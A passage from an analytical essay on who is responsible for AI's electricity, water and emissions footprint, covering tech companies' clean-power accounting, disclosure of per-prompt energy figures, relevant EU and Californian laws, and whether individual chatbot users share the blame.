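Some customers share in that decision because they spend enough for suppliers to listen to them. In Kellogg Insight's *Should I Feel Guilty about Using AI?* (2025), Matthew Roling, a climate and business scholar at Northwestern University, describes a video-game producer who considered the carbon intensity of server farms when choosing a cloud provider. If demand shifts any responsibility away from the technology companies, it shifts it mainly to buyers like this one, and much less to the student who gets a summary without asking for one.

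### Clean power and efficiency

The companies can also answer that they are already doing what their critics want. Google signed contracts for more than 12 gigawatts of clean power in 2025, its highest annual total. Amazon has invested in 712 carbon-free energy projects with a capacity of 42 gigawatts. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all report matching 100% of their electricity use with renewable energy in their latest reporting year.

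Large technology companies' emissions still rose. Amazon's rose by 16% to 80.9 million tonnes, a total that includes its deliveries and shops. Google reported an 18% rise. Smith and Nakagawa (2026), Microsoft's president and sustainability chief, reported a 25% rise at the company in *Responsibly building the AI future*. McDonnell (2026), in *Amazon’s rising carbon footprint ‘not a one-year story,’ CSO says*, reports that Amazon's emissions grew faster than its revenue for the first time since it began tracking this in 2019, and that its sustainability chief expects data-centre construction to keep pushing up the total for years.

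A company can match all its electricity with renewables while its emissions rise, partly because the matching covers only the electricity it buys for itself. Alphabet emitted 18.8 million tonnes in 2025, according to the figures in Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report*, and 15.9 million tonnes were Scope 3, mostly from making and buying goods such as servers. Brandt writes that Google's operational emissions fell by 2% and its supply-chain emissions rose by 25%. She attributes the rise to new AI infrastructure and to suppliers in the Asia-Pacific region whose grids have little clean power. Google decides how many servers to order, so it partly controls these emissions too.

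A data centre can also run on fossil power even when its owner matches its electricity use with clean power purchases. Google and Microsoft total their purchases over a year and across the world, so solar power generated in Texas at noon can make up for gas power used in Singapore at midnight. This is why companies report Scope 2 emissions in two ways. The location-based method multiplies a company's electricity use by the average emissions of the grids where it operates. The market-based method also takes account of the company's contracts and certificates for clean power. *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* (Ernst & Young, Microsoft and Meta, 2025) shows that the results differ enormously.

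| Company and period | Scope 2, location-based | Scope 2, market-based | Reduction through purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 2025 | 15.1 million tonnes | 2.8 million tonnes | 81% |
| Microsoft, year to June 2024 | 10.0 million tonnes | 0.26 million tonnes | 97% |
| Microsoft, year to June 2025 | 12.0 million tonnes | 2.7 million tonnes | 77% |
| Meta, 2024 | 6.0 million tonnes | 0.001 million tonnes | over 99.9% |

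We want to know how much the company's purchases reduce global emissions, and neither method measures exactly that. The location-based method gives a company no credit even if its contract led a bank to finance a new wind farm, while the market-based method can give full credit for a certificate from a wind farm that would have run anyway.

Microsoft's reported emissions depend heavily on the accounting method. Its location-based emissions rose by 21%, roughly in line with its growing electricity use, while its market-based emissions rose tenfold. Smith and Nakagawa explain that the company had paused its purchases of unbundled certificates, which are sold separately from the electricity, from existing plants that did not depend on the sale. It wants to spend the money on new power stations. Scope 2 made up about 60% of the rise in Microsoft's reported emissions, so much of the apparent deterioration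 comes from pausing purchases that had probably done little for the climate. This also suggests that its earlier reported emissions were too low. Google has also begun using certificates that match its consumption hour by hour, according to Trellis' *Google’s AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals*, although supplies are limited.

Data centres can draw power as soon as they open, but new power stations take time to build, so the existing grid has to supply them in the meantime. Microsoft has contracted 40 gigawatts of renewable capacity since 2020, 19 of which are operating (Microsoft's *A milestone achievement in our journey to carbon negative*). S&P Global (2026), an analysis firm, finds that about half of Microsoft's contracted carbon-free capacity is still at the planning stage, so the company will rely on thermal power stations for longer.

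Efficiency has limits too. If Google's data centres had the survey's average overhead, they would need about 41% more electricity for the same computing. That saving is considerable, but it is only slightly larger than a single year's growth of 37%. Google cannot repeat it, because overheads now take up only about 8% of its data centres' electricity. Chips and software have more room for improvement, but gains there are subject to the rebound effect.

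Google estimates that its efficiency measures and clean-energy purchases avoided more than 58 million tonnes of emissions in 2025, and that its footprint would otherwise have been five times as large. The estimate assumes that Google would have done the same amount of business without these measures. But a company with far less efficient machines would probably have found AI too expensive to offer on this scale, so the estimate exaggerates the savings, though they may still be large. Google also credits nine products, including Maps and Nest thermostats, with helping others to avoid 41 million tonnes. This is a reason to think that some of its products are worth having, but it doesn't help a town whose aquifer a data centre is draining.

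Water purchases raise a similar problem. Microsoft reports that it replenished more than 14 billion litres in its 2025 financial year, slightly more than the 13.3 billion it withdrew. But a restored wetland in a rainy region does not help people in a dry one. Smith and Nakagawa accept that global totals are not enough and promise to concentrate on the places where the company operates. Google's projects replenished 78% of the fresh water the company consumed, while its total water consumption rose by 34%.

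Some of the purchases have probably reduced emissions substantially, but meeting part of a responsibility does not show that the companies never had it. The purchases also support the premises about control and capacity, since only a party with both can sign contracts for 12 gigawatts in a year. Amazon does not dispute the principle, writing in its report, "We have a responsibility to lead meaningful climate action."

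### Governments and rivals

Brandt complains of long waits for grid connections, fragmented energy markets and regulatory bottlenecks, and says that Google is building AI infrastructure faster than the grid is shifting to clean power. Governments and their regulators can do more about most of these problems than Google can. Ruf mentions that Germany, Singapore and China have restricted new data-centre projects, as Ireland has, so governments can evidently also limit the growth of consumption.

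Competition also pushes companies to build before clean electricity is available. Suppose two companies can each open a gas-powered data centre now or wait a year for clean electricity. If both wait, neither loses customers to the other, but if only one waits, it does. So each does better by building now, whatever the other does, even if both would prefer that everyone wait. Roling calls this a race and says the companies will take electricity wherever they can find it, often from coal or gas. Brandt told Trellis that Google has not ruled out natural gas for new data centres in the short term.

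Competition is a good excuse for only some decisions. It hardly explains why a company would choose a less efficient cooling system if a better one would cost a tiny fraction of the data centre's price. It explains much better why a company will not wait a year for a wind farm, or build half as much as its rivals. Competition also reduces a company's blame more than its responsibility to help fix the problem. A company that cannot safely slow down alone can still call for rules that would slow everyone down equally. If it campaigns against such rules, it can no longer use their absence as an excuse.

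Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem for AI risks generally in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. A developer that takes more care bears the cost, while society gets the benefit, so the developers most responsible for a risk have reasons not to act on it. They conclude that governments must change the incentives through regulation, liability, compulsory insurance or transparency rules. They also warn that competition tempts developers to press governments for weaker rules, which could undermine both developers' precautions and government regulation.

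Because only governments can bind all the competitors, the objection defeats the claim that the companies bear more responsibility than any other party, at least for limiting the overall growth of AI's energy use. The objection is much weaker where a company could act alone at a modest cost, as with cooling, default settings and, in many cases, the choice of site. It is also no reason to shift responsibility to users, who have even less power over the rules than the companies do.

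### Whom scholars and experts name

Researchers mostly hold developers responsible for reducing AI's environmental footprint. For *The ethics in sustainable AI*, Kudina, van Uffelen and colleagues (2026) searched Scopus on 4 March 2024 for work on AI and environmental impact. They narrowed 742 English-language publications to 92 that discuss AI's own footprint, then recorded who was held responsible for reducing it in each one. A publication could name several parties, so they counted 127 ascriptions of responsibility.

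| Party named | Ascriptions | Share of the 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 73 | 57% |
| Engineering researchers | 22 | 17% |
| Policymakers | 17 | 13% |
| Users | 6 | 5% |
| Researchers in AI ethics | 4 | 3% |
| Several disciplines together | 3 | 2% |
| Unclear | 2 | 2% |

Developers thus come up about twelve times as often as users. But the term includes people outside large technology companies, such as a doctoral student who trains a small model, and data-centre operators and electricity suppliers do not appear in the table. The choice of topics also affected the result. Of the 92 publications, 38 dealt only with training, in which users take no direct part, and just two dealt only with use. Only five mentioned water, and three mentioned the rebound effect.

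Most of the publications came from computer science, engineering and the natural sciences. People in these fields tend to write for other developers about problems that developers can solve, and the remedy they proposed most often was more efficient software. Kudina and colleagues criticise this tendency. They regard AI's footprint as "a problem of many hands", caused by many parties, and think that looking for one responsible party obscures this. When they repeated their literature search in September 2025, it returned 2,144 publications, nearly three times as many as the first time, although they expected most to be irrelevant.

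Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 AI experts from 37 countries for a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which participants see one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and can then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, the experts rated how responsible seven kinds of party were for 24 AI risks, from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). The median rating for developers of general-purpose models was 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies received similar ratings for most. The experts rated users and other affected people as at most moderately responsible.

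Environmental harm was one of the 24 risks the experts rated. They put the chance of it causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or at least 100 billion dollars in losses, at 12%, even if organisations and governments took pragmatic measures. Only four other risks stayed above 10% under those conditions. But participants rated only the risks they knew about, and 34 of the 272 claimed expertise in environmental harm, the smallest group for any risk. One participant thought regulators needed to decide on the construction of data centres and on environmental impacts over AI's whole life cycle, while another partly blamed consumers for using AI where a simple search would do.

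We should be careful about applying the study's general pattern to electricity and water. A developer can build safeguards against risks such as cyberattacks into a model, and they work wherever people use it. But the model's environmental footprint depends heavily on the data centre's site and power supply, which the operator chooses. Google is both developer and operator, but a developer that rents its computers from another company may have little say in either. Saeri and colleagues put operators in a separate group, infrastructure providers, and the experts gave that group comparatively low responsibility for AI risks as a whole.

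These counts would not settle the matter even if they were perfectly representative. A publication can name developers without implying that users have no duty or that developers have most of it, so 73 mentions to 6 does not measure how responsibility is divided. Publications also copy one another's assumptions, and experts in a Delphi study can move towards the majority without learning anything new. Using the study to support the argument from control, benefit and capacity raises another problem, because Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a combination of capability, causal influence and obligation, and did not ask about each separately. A high rating therefore already includes the judgement that a party ought to act, and cannot show that this duty follows from its power to act.

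Experts' opinions are more useful on the factual premises, such as who can reduce energy use and at what cost, because engineers know more about this than most people do. On the moral question, the reasons experts give matter more than how many of them agree. One participant compared AI developers with social media platforms, arguing that individuals are responsible for spreading misinformation but that the platforms are "the best point of intervention". That reason applies well to an AI summary that a company could switch off for everyone, but much less well to a coal-fired power station that a utility keeps open.

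## What companies disclose and what users can know

We can blame people for an effect only if they knew about it or should have found out. Few users know the footprint of their AI requests, so whether they are to blame depends almost entirely on whether they should have found out.

How hard people should look for information about AI's footprint depends partly on the stakes and on how easy the information is to find. If another party has hidden it, much of the fault passes to that party. But people can be at fault without knowing exact figures, as when someone pours solvent into a stream without knowing how many fish will die. A student could be at fault for generating dozens of pointless videos if they knew only that a video takes far more electricity than a line of text.

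Companies, unlike users, can measure the environmental footprint of their own machines. A company that knows its figures but does not publish them cannot claim ignorance, and it has little standing to criticize users for carelessness.

### What a user can find out today

Users can estimate the emissions of their AI use, but only roughly. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of published energy estimates, has a free web calculator in which users enter the number of answers, images and agent tasks in a typical day. It returns a rough energy total with a range, and the emissions for the electricity grid of any of 212 countries. The calculator cannot tell users which model they used or where the computation ran, so those who don't know have to settle for typical values. Marketplace's *How much is AI contributing to climate change?* (2026) slightly overstates the problem in claiming that a driver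 can use an app to look up the emissions of a trip to the supermarket, but nobody can look up the emissions of asking ChatGPT what to cook.

Company reports help even less with a single question. Google and Microsoft publish company-wide emissions, but Masanet told Marketplace that almost no technology company's report has a separate line for AI. *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street* (Raimonde and Maxwell, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had published no emissions figures by August 2026. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher whose company assesses the climate impact of AI models, said that many business customers want to make sustainable choices but are "just flying blind". Her team often has to study openly available models as stand-ins for the closed ones.

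Disclosure of AI models' energy use and emissions was never common, and it has declined. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) examines 754 notable models released between 2010 and the first quarter of 2025, drawn from a list kept by the research group Epoch AI. Disclosure was direct if the developer published a measured or estimated figure for energy or emissions. It was indirect if the developer published the amount of training computation or released the model itself, so that outsiders could estimate the figure. No developer disclosed anything directly before 2019, and only 17% of the models from 2010 to 2018 allowed an indirect estimate. Direct disclosure peaked in 2022, at 10% of that year's notable models, then fell sharply as models became commercial products. By early 2025, most notable models again came with no usable information.

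Luccioni and colleagues also examined usage data from OpenRouter, a platform that gives software developers access to many companies' models and publishes how much text each one processes. Among its 20 most used models in May 2025, 84% of tokens went through models with no disclosure, 14% through models with indirect disclosure and 2% through the only one with direct disclosure, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. These shares may not hold for the public, because OpenRouter's customers are mostly not the people who type questions into ChatGPT. They probably also overstate how much users could learn, because Meta's published emissions for its Llama models cover training, not individual answers.

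Since that count, three companies have published figures for a single prompt, all in the summer of 2025. Bahi began searching for energy estimates in late October 2026 and found no others from the companies. Microsoft now reports water and power measures for individual data centres, according to Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test* (2026). Residents of a town with a Microsoft data centre may therefore now learn more about its local footprint than Microsoft's AI users can learn about their own.

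### Three figures for one prompt

Before the companies published anything, the figure most people saw was 3 Wh for a ChatGPT request, or ten times a Google search. Luccioni and colleagues trace it to a 2023 interview with Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, who said that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. A researcher combined his remark with Google's 2009 figure of 0.3 Wh per search, and many news articles repeated the result. Hennessy had no connection with OpenAI, and his remark may well have been about money rather than energy. A careful student who looked up the answer in early 2025 would therefore have found a figure about nine times too high, judging by what OpenAI said a few months later.

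In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a blog post that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh of electricity and a fifteenth of a teaspoon of water. He did not explain how he got these figures, which equipment he counted, or whether the average covers images and long reasoning answers.

A month later, the French company Mistral, working with a consulting firm and the French environmental agency, published a life-cycle study of one of its models. The study put a 400-token answer, roughly a page of text, at 1.14 grams of CO₂ equivalent and 45 millilitres of water, but did not give the energy used per answer.

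Google's account is the most detailed. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, all Google employees, measured the power supplied to the machines behind the Gemini assistant. They counted the AI chips, the ordinary processors and memory that support them, the machines kept idle in case of a surge in demand, and the building's cooling and power conversion. The median text prompt used 0.24 Wh, about as much as nine seconds of television, and 0.26 millilitres of water. Counting only the busy AI chips, as many earlier studies did, would have given 0.10 Wh. Google left out training, data storage, the internet connection and the user's phone or laptop.

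Water figures depend heavily on what a company counts. Mistral's is about 170 times Google's, but Google counts only water used for cooling at the data centre, while Mistral's life-cycle study covers much more than that. Axios reports that Meta is the only one of the big four companies to publish the water used to generate its electricity, and the researcher Alex de Vries-Gao calculated that this was about 24 times what Meta's data centres used directly. If the same ratio held at Google, the median prompt would consume about 6.5 millilitres, but de Vries-Gao warns that nobody knows whether it does. Peter Gleick, a water researcher, doubts that it is fair to hold technology companies accountable for water used at power stations, though he considers the question legitimate. That fairness doesn't matter to a user who wants to know the effects of a request, because the water is consumed either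 way.

#### Median and mean

The median is the middle value, so half the prompts use less electricity and half use more. Suppose a university's staff and students send 100 requests in an hour. Of these, 94 are short questions that use 0.3 Wh each, five are reasoning requests that use 5 Wh each, and one is an agent task that uses 150 Wh. The median is 0.3 Wh. The total is about 203 Wh, so the mean is about 2 Wh, nearly seven times the median. Multiplying the median by 100 would give 30 Wh and miss 85% of the electricity.

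Google chose the median because a few heavy prompts distort the mean, making it unrepresentative of a typical user's request. The median is a good choice for telling the student about an ordinary question, which is the purpose of Google's paper despite the word "scale" in its title. It is a poor basis for judging Google's total, which requires the mean and the number of prompts. Google's text prompts presumably vary less than the prompts in the university example, because they exclude images and video.

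#### Where the electricity comes from

Google's figure for emissions per prompt is market-based, so it reflects the clean power the company buys. It also includes a share of the emissions from making the AI chips. Using location-based figures can change which of two services a customer sees as lower-emitting.

Suppose two providers each use 1,000 kWh to serve a university for a month. The first runs on a coal-heavy grid that emits 0.7 kilograms per kWh and buys certificates from a distant wind farm to cover all its use. The second runs on a grid with plenty of hydropower that emits 0.05 kilograms per kWh, and it buys no certificates. The location-based figures are 700 kilograms for the first provider and 50 for the second. The market-based figures are 0 and roughly 50. A university that sees only market-based figures will choose the first provider, although its grid emits 14 times as much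 per kWh. For this reason, Luccioni and colleagues want governments to require location-based reporting for AI services.

For one text prompt, the difference hardly matters. On a grid that emits 0.4 kilograms per kWh, a 0.24 Wh prompt causes about 0.1 grams of emissions. If purchases lowered that by 81%, as they did Alphabet's reported Scope 2 emissions in 2025, it would be about 0.02 grams. Most of the improvement Google reports comes from efficiency. Between May 2024 and May 2025, the energy of the median prompt fell 33-fold and its emissions 44-fold, so purchases and other changes account for only the remaining factor of 1.3. The fall also implies that the median prompt used about 8 Wh in May 2024, so any figure a user finds may be badly out of date within a year.

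### Reasoning, video and agents

The three companies' figures are for short chat answers or something close to them, and users now ask for much more. Bahi collected 134 estimates from 13 sources and tried to make them comparable. Where a source had counted only the AI chips, he multiplied its figure by 1.72, a ratio from Google's measurements, to allow for the rest of the server and the building. He then used the median of the best-matched estimates as a reference value.

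| Task | Reference value | Range | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 0.16–0.99 Wh | Seven estimates from several groups |
| One image | 1.2 Wh | 0.63–13 Wh | Three estimates |
| Answer from a reasoning model | 4.7 Wh | 1.1–34 Wh | Ten estimates, nine from a single modelling study |
| Short video clip | 124 Wh | 4.3–944 Wh | Three estimates, all for openly available models |
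| One task given to a coding agent | 150 Wh | 60–290 Wh | One analyst's estimate |
| A programmer's day with coding agents | 2,150 Wh | 1,200–5,900 Wh | Usage logs of two people |

The energy figure for short answers is fairly reliable. Five independent estimates for ordinary chat systems, including Altman's and Google's, range from 0.24 to 0.42 Wh. This agreement is some reason to believe Altman's estimate, even though he did not explain how he got it.

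The other figures are much weaker, though several probably have the right order of magnitude. Rottenberg and colleagues cite an IEA estimate of about 115 Wh for a six-second video, close to Bahi's 124. For reasoning, *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) found that problem-solving tasks used on average 25 times as much energy per response as text conversation, while Bahi's values imply a factor of 14. The agent figures are the least certain. Agents reread a growing record of their work at every step, and no provider has said how much energy this takes. One of the two analysts behind the estimates assumed that rereading takes from 1% to 25% of the energy of reading new text, and this assumption causes most of the spread. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a literature review, describes the energy consumption of agents as "largely unexplored".

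Even a provider's own customers could not accurately estimate their energy use by counting tokens. In tests reported in *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), an agent working through its steps one at a time used 63 times as much energy per output token as a server handling many requests at full capacity. Chips draw power while the agent waits for a tool to finish, whereas the busy server spreads its power use over many users. Energy use therefore depends as much on how fully the provider uses its machines, which users can't see, as on what the user asks for.

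So the knowledge condition applies differently to different uses. A student who asks short questions doesn't know the exact footprint, but the best evidence puts it so low that this hardly matters. A programmer who runs agents all day may use thousands of times as much, so not knowing the exact footprint matters a good deal. The programmer can find out that the amount is large, perhaps from Bahi's calculator, but could easily misjudge it by a factor of three. That knowledge is enough to make deliberate waste hard to excuse, but not to choose sensibly between two agents that do the same job, because no provider publishes measurements for its agents.

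### The charge of selective disclosure

Some critics think the published figures do more harm than good. The climate and energy writer Ketan Joshi responded to Google's paper in the week it appeared with *Big tech's selective disclosure masks AI's real climate impact*. He objects that a median conceals the total, that Google left out images and video although it could clearly measure them, and that per-query figures shift attention to consumers. He compares this to the way fossil fuel companies popularised the personal "carbon footprint". He also suspects that a large share of text generation happens without users clearly intending it, because companies build it into search engines and office software.

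His best point is that Google omitted video, even though it had a working method and video is where a user would most need the answer. His complaint about the median is partly right, but he is wrong that Google does not reveal which way its data are skewed. In the passage he quotes, Google writes that a small subset of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy, so the mean must be higher than the median. We still don't know by how much.

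I would separate two uses of a per-query figure.

Users need a per-query figure to know the effect of a request, but that figure is misleading when a company offers it in answer to a question about the industry's total. Google publishes totals, but nobody outside the company can connect them to its per-prompt figure, because it has published neither the mean per prompt nor the number of prompts.

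In *AI Greenwashing?*, a paper for the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, Potasznik (2026) compares the environmental claims of Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Meta with outside evidence. She looks for "press release ethics", in which a company reassures the public and then quietly backs away. She rates Microsoft neutral on energy because its statements did not contradict its practice, and it admitted that fossil fuels still supply much of today's electricity. She is harsher on minerals. Microsoft's 2025 report described a recycling firm it had invested in as already keeping rare metals in use, but the firm's first commercial plant was not due to open until 2026. Amazon advertised a Kindle battery made with 100% recycled cobalt, but recycled material made up at most 18% of the whole device.

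These two examples are specific and easy to check, but Potasznik's case against OpenAI is weaker. OpenAI staff had told users on a forum that the company ran on 100% renewable energy because Microsoft's data centres did. Potasznik takes Microsoft's rising emissions as a refutation, but emissions can rise even while a company matches all its electricity with renewable purchases. The better objection is that users would naturally take the claim to mean the machines ran on renewable power, which annual matching doesn't guarantee.

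### Why companies publish so little

Competition is the most common reason given for disclosing little. Boris Gamazaychikov, who advises companies on AI's environmental impact, told Axios that firms are reluctant to share much while they compete and answer to shareholders. The concern has some basis, since rivals could use the energy per answer as a hint about a model's size and running costs. Luccioni and colleagues reply that food companies also compete and still list their ingredients. A company could also publish a broad range, such as "under 1 Wh", which would give users nearly all the useful information while revealing little to rivals.

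Another reason is that there is no standard way yet to measure emissions from training and hardware, as Maura Hodge, who leads KPMG's sustainability work in the United States, told Raimonde and Maxwell. Each answer's share of the training energy depends on how many answers the model will give, which the developer can't know on the day of release. If training takes 50 GWh and the model gives 100 billion answers, each answer's share is 0.5 Wh, more than the answer itself uses. If it gives a trillion, the share is 0.05 Wh. This explains only the missing training figures, not why Amazon, according to de Vries-Gao, does not publish how much electricity it uses, although it reports matching all of it with renewable energy.

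Investors have also stopped asking for disclosure. Funds focused on environmental and social themes took in about 485 billion dollars in 2021 and lost 82 billion in 2025. Todd Cort, who teaches sustainability at Yale, asked what incentive a company has to discuss a risk when neither the law nor its shareholders require it. This explains why companies stay silent but doesn't justify it, because most of the people who need the information to judge their own conduct are not shareholders.

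Luccioni and colleagues add that exaggerated estimates damage developers' reputations and make them even less willing to publish. The companies can break this cycle more easily than anyone else. The 3 Wh figure spread because no better figure was available, and it lost influence once OpenAI and Google published their own.

#### Energy labels

An energy label would let users compare models without reading companies' disclosures. The AI Energy Score, which Luccioni and Gamazaychikov helped to develop, tests models on the same type of chip with the same tasks and rates their efficiency in stars. Running 1,000 queries took 0.06 Wh with the smallest model, which extracts answers from a given text, and 3,426 Wh with the largest, which writes its own. The score measures one request at a time, which Google's researchers consider unrealistic because commercial services process many together. It also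 works best for models that anyone can download, but most people use closed ones.

Labels need a sensible unit. Energy per token, as Ruf suggests, would favour models that give needlessly long answers. Token counts are also unreliable. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compared models by their measured energy use and found that ranking them by token count put 18% to 24% of pairs in the wrong order. The same study found that, among models scoring above 80% on a hard mathematics test, chip energy per correct answer ranged from 1.5 to 50 Wh, depending on the model and the hardware. A label showing this figure would let a university see that one service uses 33 times as much energy as another for similar results. It would have to cover several kinds of task, since a model that uses little energy on mathematics may use a lot on summarising.

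### What the law requires, and whom it informs

The most relevant rule is in the European Union (EU) AI Act, which requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to keep technical documentation, including each model's known or estimated energy consumption. They must give it to the EU's AI Office or to national authorities on request. The Act's separate list of information for businesses that build products on a model doesn't include energy consumption. Developers of freely available open-source models are exempt unless their models pose a systemic risk.

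Another EU law requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy and water use each year to a European database. The public can see national and EU totals, and operators can withhold business secrets. The reports do not separate AI from other work, so they would not help a user even if every building's figures were public.

California has gone further for companies as a whole. A state law, SB 253, requires companies that do business there and have more than 1 billion dollars in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions worldwide. The detailed regulation took effect on 12 October 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Climate Disclosure Update* (2026), and the first reports, covering Scope 1 and 2, were due on 10 November. The law covers about 2,500 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

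In a preliminary ruling one day before the deadline, a federal appeals court left the Scope 1 and 2 duties in place but blocked the Scope 3 reports due in 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that a firm would have to collect its suppliers' data or rely on industry averages to report Scope 3 emissions, and the court thought neither was accurate enough to justify forcing companies to speak. If the trial court finds that the Scope 3 rules can't be separated from the rest of the law, California will probably be unable to enforce any of it.

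This matters more for AI than for most industries because OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX. Raimonde and Maxwell point out that the two companies could class the resulting emissions as Scope 3. They could then comply fully while leaving out most of their footprint. Outsiders are estimating the missing figures. Joshi (2026), in *State of AI Climate Impact 2026*, cites an analysis in which Anthropic's planned data centres could emit nearly 20 million tonnes a year, and says the company has never disclosed any energy or emissions data that might confirm or correct it. Anthropic told Raimonde and Maxwell that it was working with a carbon-accounting firm to meet the Californian rules, and OpenAI told them it was coordinating with its data-centre partners.

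California had also argued that its law would prevent misleading climate claims. The court found no evidence that companies that talk about climate change routinely mislead people. That finding weakens the general charge of greenwashing, but it barely affects Joshi's complaint, because an accurate figure for a text prompt can still leave out video.

The UN Secretary-General's AI Environmental Transparency Initiative asks for more disclosure than any of these laws requires, but it has no legal force. According to UNU, it aims to make companies' footprints public and comparable, mainly so that governments can make better policy.

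| Measure | What companies report | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Energy consumption of each general-purpose model | Regulators, on request |
| EU data-centre reporting | Energy and water use of each large data centre | Regulators; the public sees mainly totals |
| California's SB 253 | A company's Scope 1 and 2 emissions | Everyone |
| UN initiative | Carbon, water and land footprints, if companies agree | Everyone |

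None of the four would show the student what one question used. The EU's regulators can obtain the closest figure, a model's energy consumption, but the law doesn't require them or the developer to share it with the university that pays for the licence. Gamazaychikov expects no new regulation soon and thinks pressure from business customers will bring more disclosure. Amazon's sustainability chief, Kara Hurst, says she would welcome a single reporting standard for everyone who builds data centres, but Amazon could publish its electricity use without waiting for one, and de Vries-Gao ranks it last of the four big companies for transparency.

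## Whether individual users share the responsibility

Twenty text prompts a day use about 1.75 kWh of electricity a year, if each uses the 0.24 Wh that Google measured for its median prompt. The United Kingdom generates around 4,500 kWh per person per year for homes, services and industry, according to Ritchie in *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT?* Twenty prompts a day would amount to about 0.04% of that.

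Innes (2026), in *Should we worry about the environmental impact of our own use*, multiplies ChatGPT's 2.5 billion prompts a day by the same 0.24 Wh per prompt and gets 600 megawatt-hours a day, or 0.22 TWh a year. That is roughly what 73,000 homes would use at 3,000 kWh a year each. The world's data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, so these prompts account for less than 0.05% of the total.

The second sum multiplies OpenAI's traffic by Google's energy figure. With the 0.34 Wh that Altman gave for ChatGPT, the result would be 0.31 TWh. The prompt count dates from July 2025 and is probably higher by now, although ABC News' *AI is an energy and water hog* (2026) still gave the same number in June 2026. Neither sum includes training, images, video, agents or the AI that companies build into search engines and office software.

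Suppose ChatGPT now answers 10 billion prompts a day, with one in ten going to a reasoning model at 4.7 Wh, Bahi's reference value, and the rest using 0.34 Wh each. The total would be about 2.8 TWh a year, which is thirteen times the original sum but only 0.6% of what data centres used in 2025. Even under these assumptions, ordinary chat is a small part of AI's electricity use.

### Whether small amounts add up

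Andy Masley, an independent writer on AI, argues that people can stop worrying about their own chatbot use. In *Is AI as Bad for the Environment as Everyone Thinks?* (Bateman and Masley, 2026), he estimates that it would take 200 to 1,000 prompts, presumably per day, to raise an average person's emissions and water use by 1%, so the student's twenty prompts would add 0.1% at most. Benjamin Todd, whose essay Innes summarises, also considers personal AI use trivial next to donating money or changing other habits.

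In *For the climate, little things don't add up*, Masley answers the common argument that small things add up by arguing that they do so in tonnes but not as a share of emissions. If an activity causes one ten-thousandth of one person's emissions, it will cause about one ten-thousandth of everyone's, because multiplying both numbers by eight billion doesn't change the ratio. He gives the example of a man who pauses his microwave a second early. If everyone did the same, they would save more energy than he will use in his life, but this would still be a useless way to deal with climate change. All AI, including chatbots, caused about 30 million of the 41,600 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted worldwide in 2024, or 0.07%.

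Masley makes an error that weakens his own case. He puts the emissions of 100 prompts at 28 grams and says they add 0.007% to an American's daily emissions. The average American emits about 40 kilograms a day, so the share is nearer 0.07%. He then explains why AI's share of world emissions is ten times larger than its share of a chatbot user's emissions, but with the error corrected, the two shares are about equal.

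The ratio argument applies to an average user at one point in time. Aczel and colleagues project 158 million tonnes of emissions from AI in 2030, almost 0.4% of the world's 2024 emissions. Transformer's *We're getting the argument about AI's environmental impact all wrong* treats a single query's impact as negligible and focuses on future growth instead. If a few people use AI far more than the rest, we can infer little about their footprints from a small average.

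Masley's argument about priorities is better. People will change only a few habits for the climate, so campaigners should ask for the changes that matter most. Giving up chatbots would save little, since making coffee emits more than 100 prompts do. Masley compares three people. Freddy, who sends ChatGPT 2,000 prompts a day, stops for a year and saves 0.2 tonnes. Bob goes vegan for a year and saves 0.4 tonnes. Kate spends the year on a 500-member committee that keeps a nuclear power station open for another decade, and her share of the saving is 70,000 tonnes.

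Kate's figure is correct only if the committee succeeds and the plant would otherwise have closed. If the campaign had only one chance in a thousand of making the difference, her expected saving would be 70 tonnes, still 350 times Freddy's. So Masley is right about where a person's effort does most good. But that doesn't mean Freddy may ignore his prompts, because he could cut them and join Kate's committee as well. Masley replies that attention is scarce and that minor appeals crowd out important ones. That is a reason not to run a public campaign about prompts, but it has little bearing on a student deciding alone whether to ask a chatbot for a recipe.

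Masley also warns that someone who gives up a tiny source of emissions will probably replace it with a larger one. This is plausible for chatbots. A laptop drawing 30 watts uses 0.24 Wh in about 29 seconds, so a prompt offsets its own energy use if it lets the student close the laptop half a minute earlier, but not if it leads to another hour of tinkering.

Innes accepts the arithmetic for a single prompt but argues that "negligible" doesn't describe the total when a couple of billion people each send a hundred or so a day. He is right about the word, but his example is weaker than he suggests. Two billion people each sending a hundred prompts a day would use about 17.5 TWh a year at 0.24 Wh per prompt. That is a lot of electricity, yet data centres' annual use grew by about 70 TWh in 2025 alone. ChatGPT's actual users also send far fewer prompts. Innes puts their number at roughly 900 million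 a week, which works out at fewer than three prompts a day each.

Sasha Luccioni thinks users have a choice and should exercise it. "You can opt out," she told ABC News, and she would not use a chatbot for multiplication, directions, shop opening hours or a biscuit recipe. Kaveh Madani, who co-wrote the UNU report, advises people to avoid AI whenever they can and to keep their prompts short. Luccioni's advice is easy to follow, since a cookbook has the same recipe, and that is a good enough reason to follow it even when the saving is tiny. She thinks productivity gains account for only a small part of what people now do with AI, but this is her impression, and nobody can verify it without the companies' usage records.

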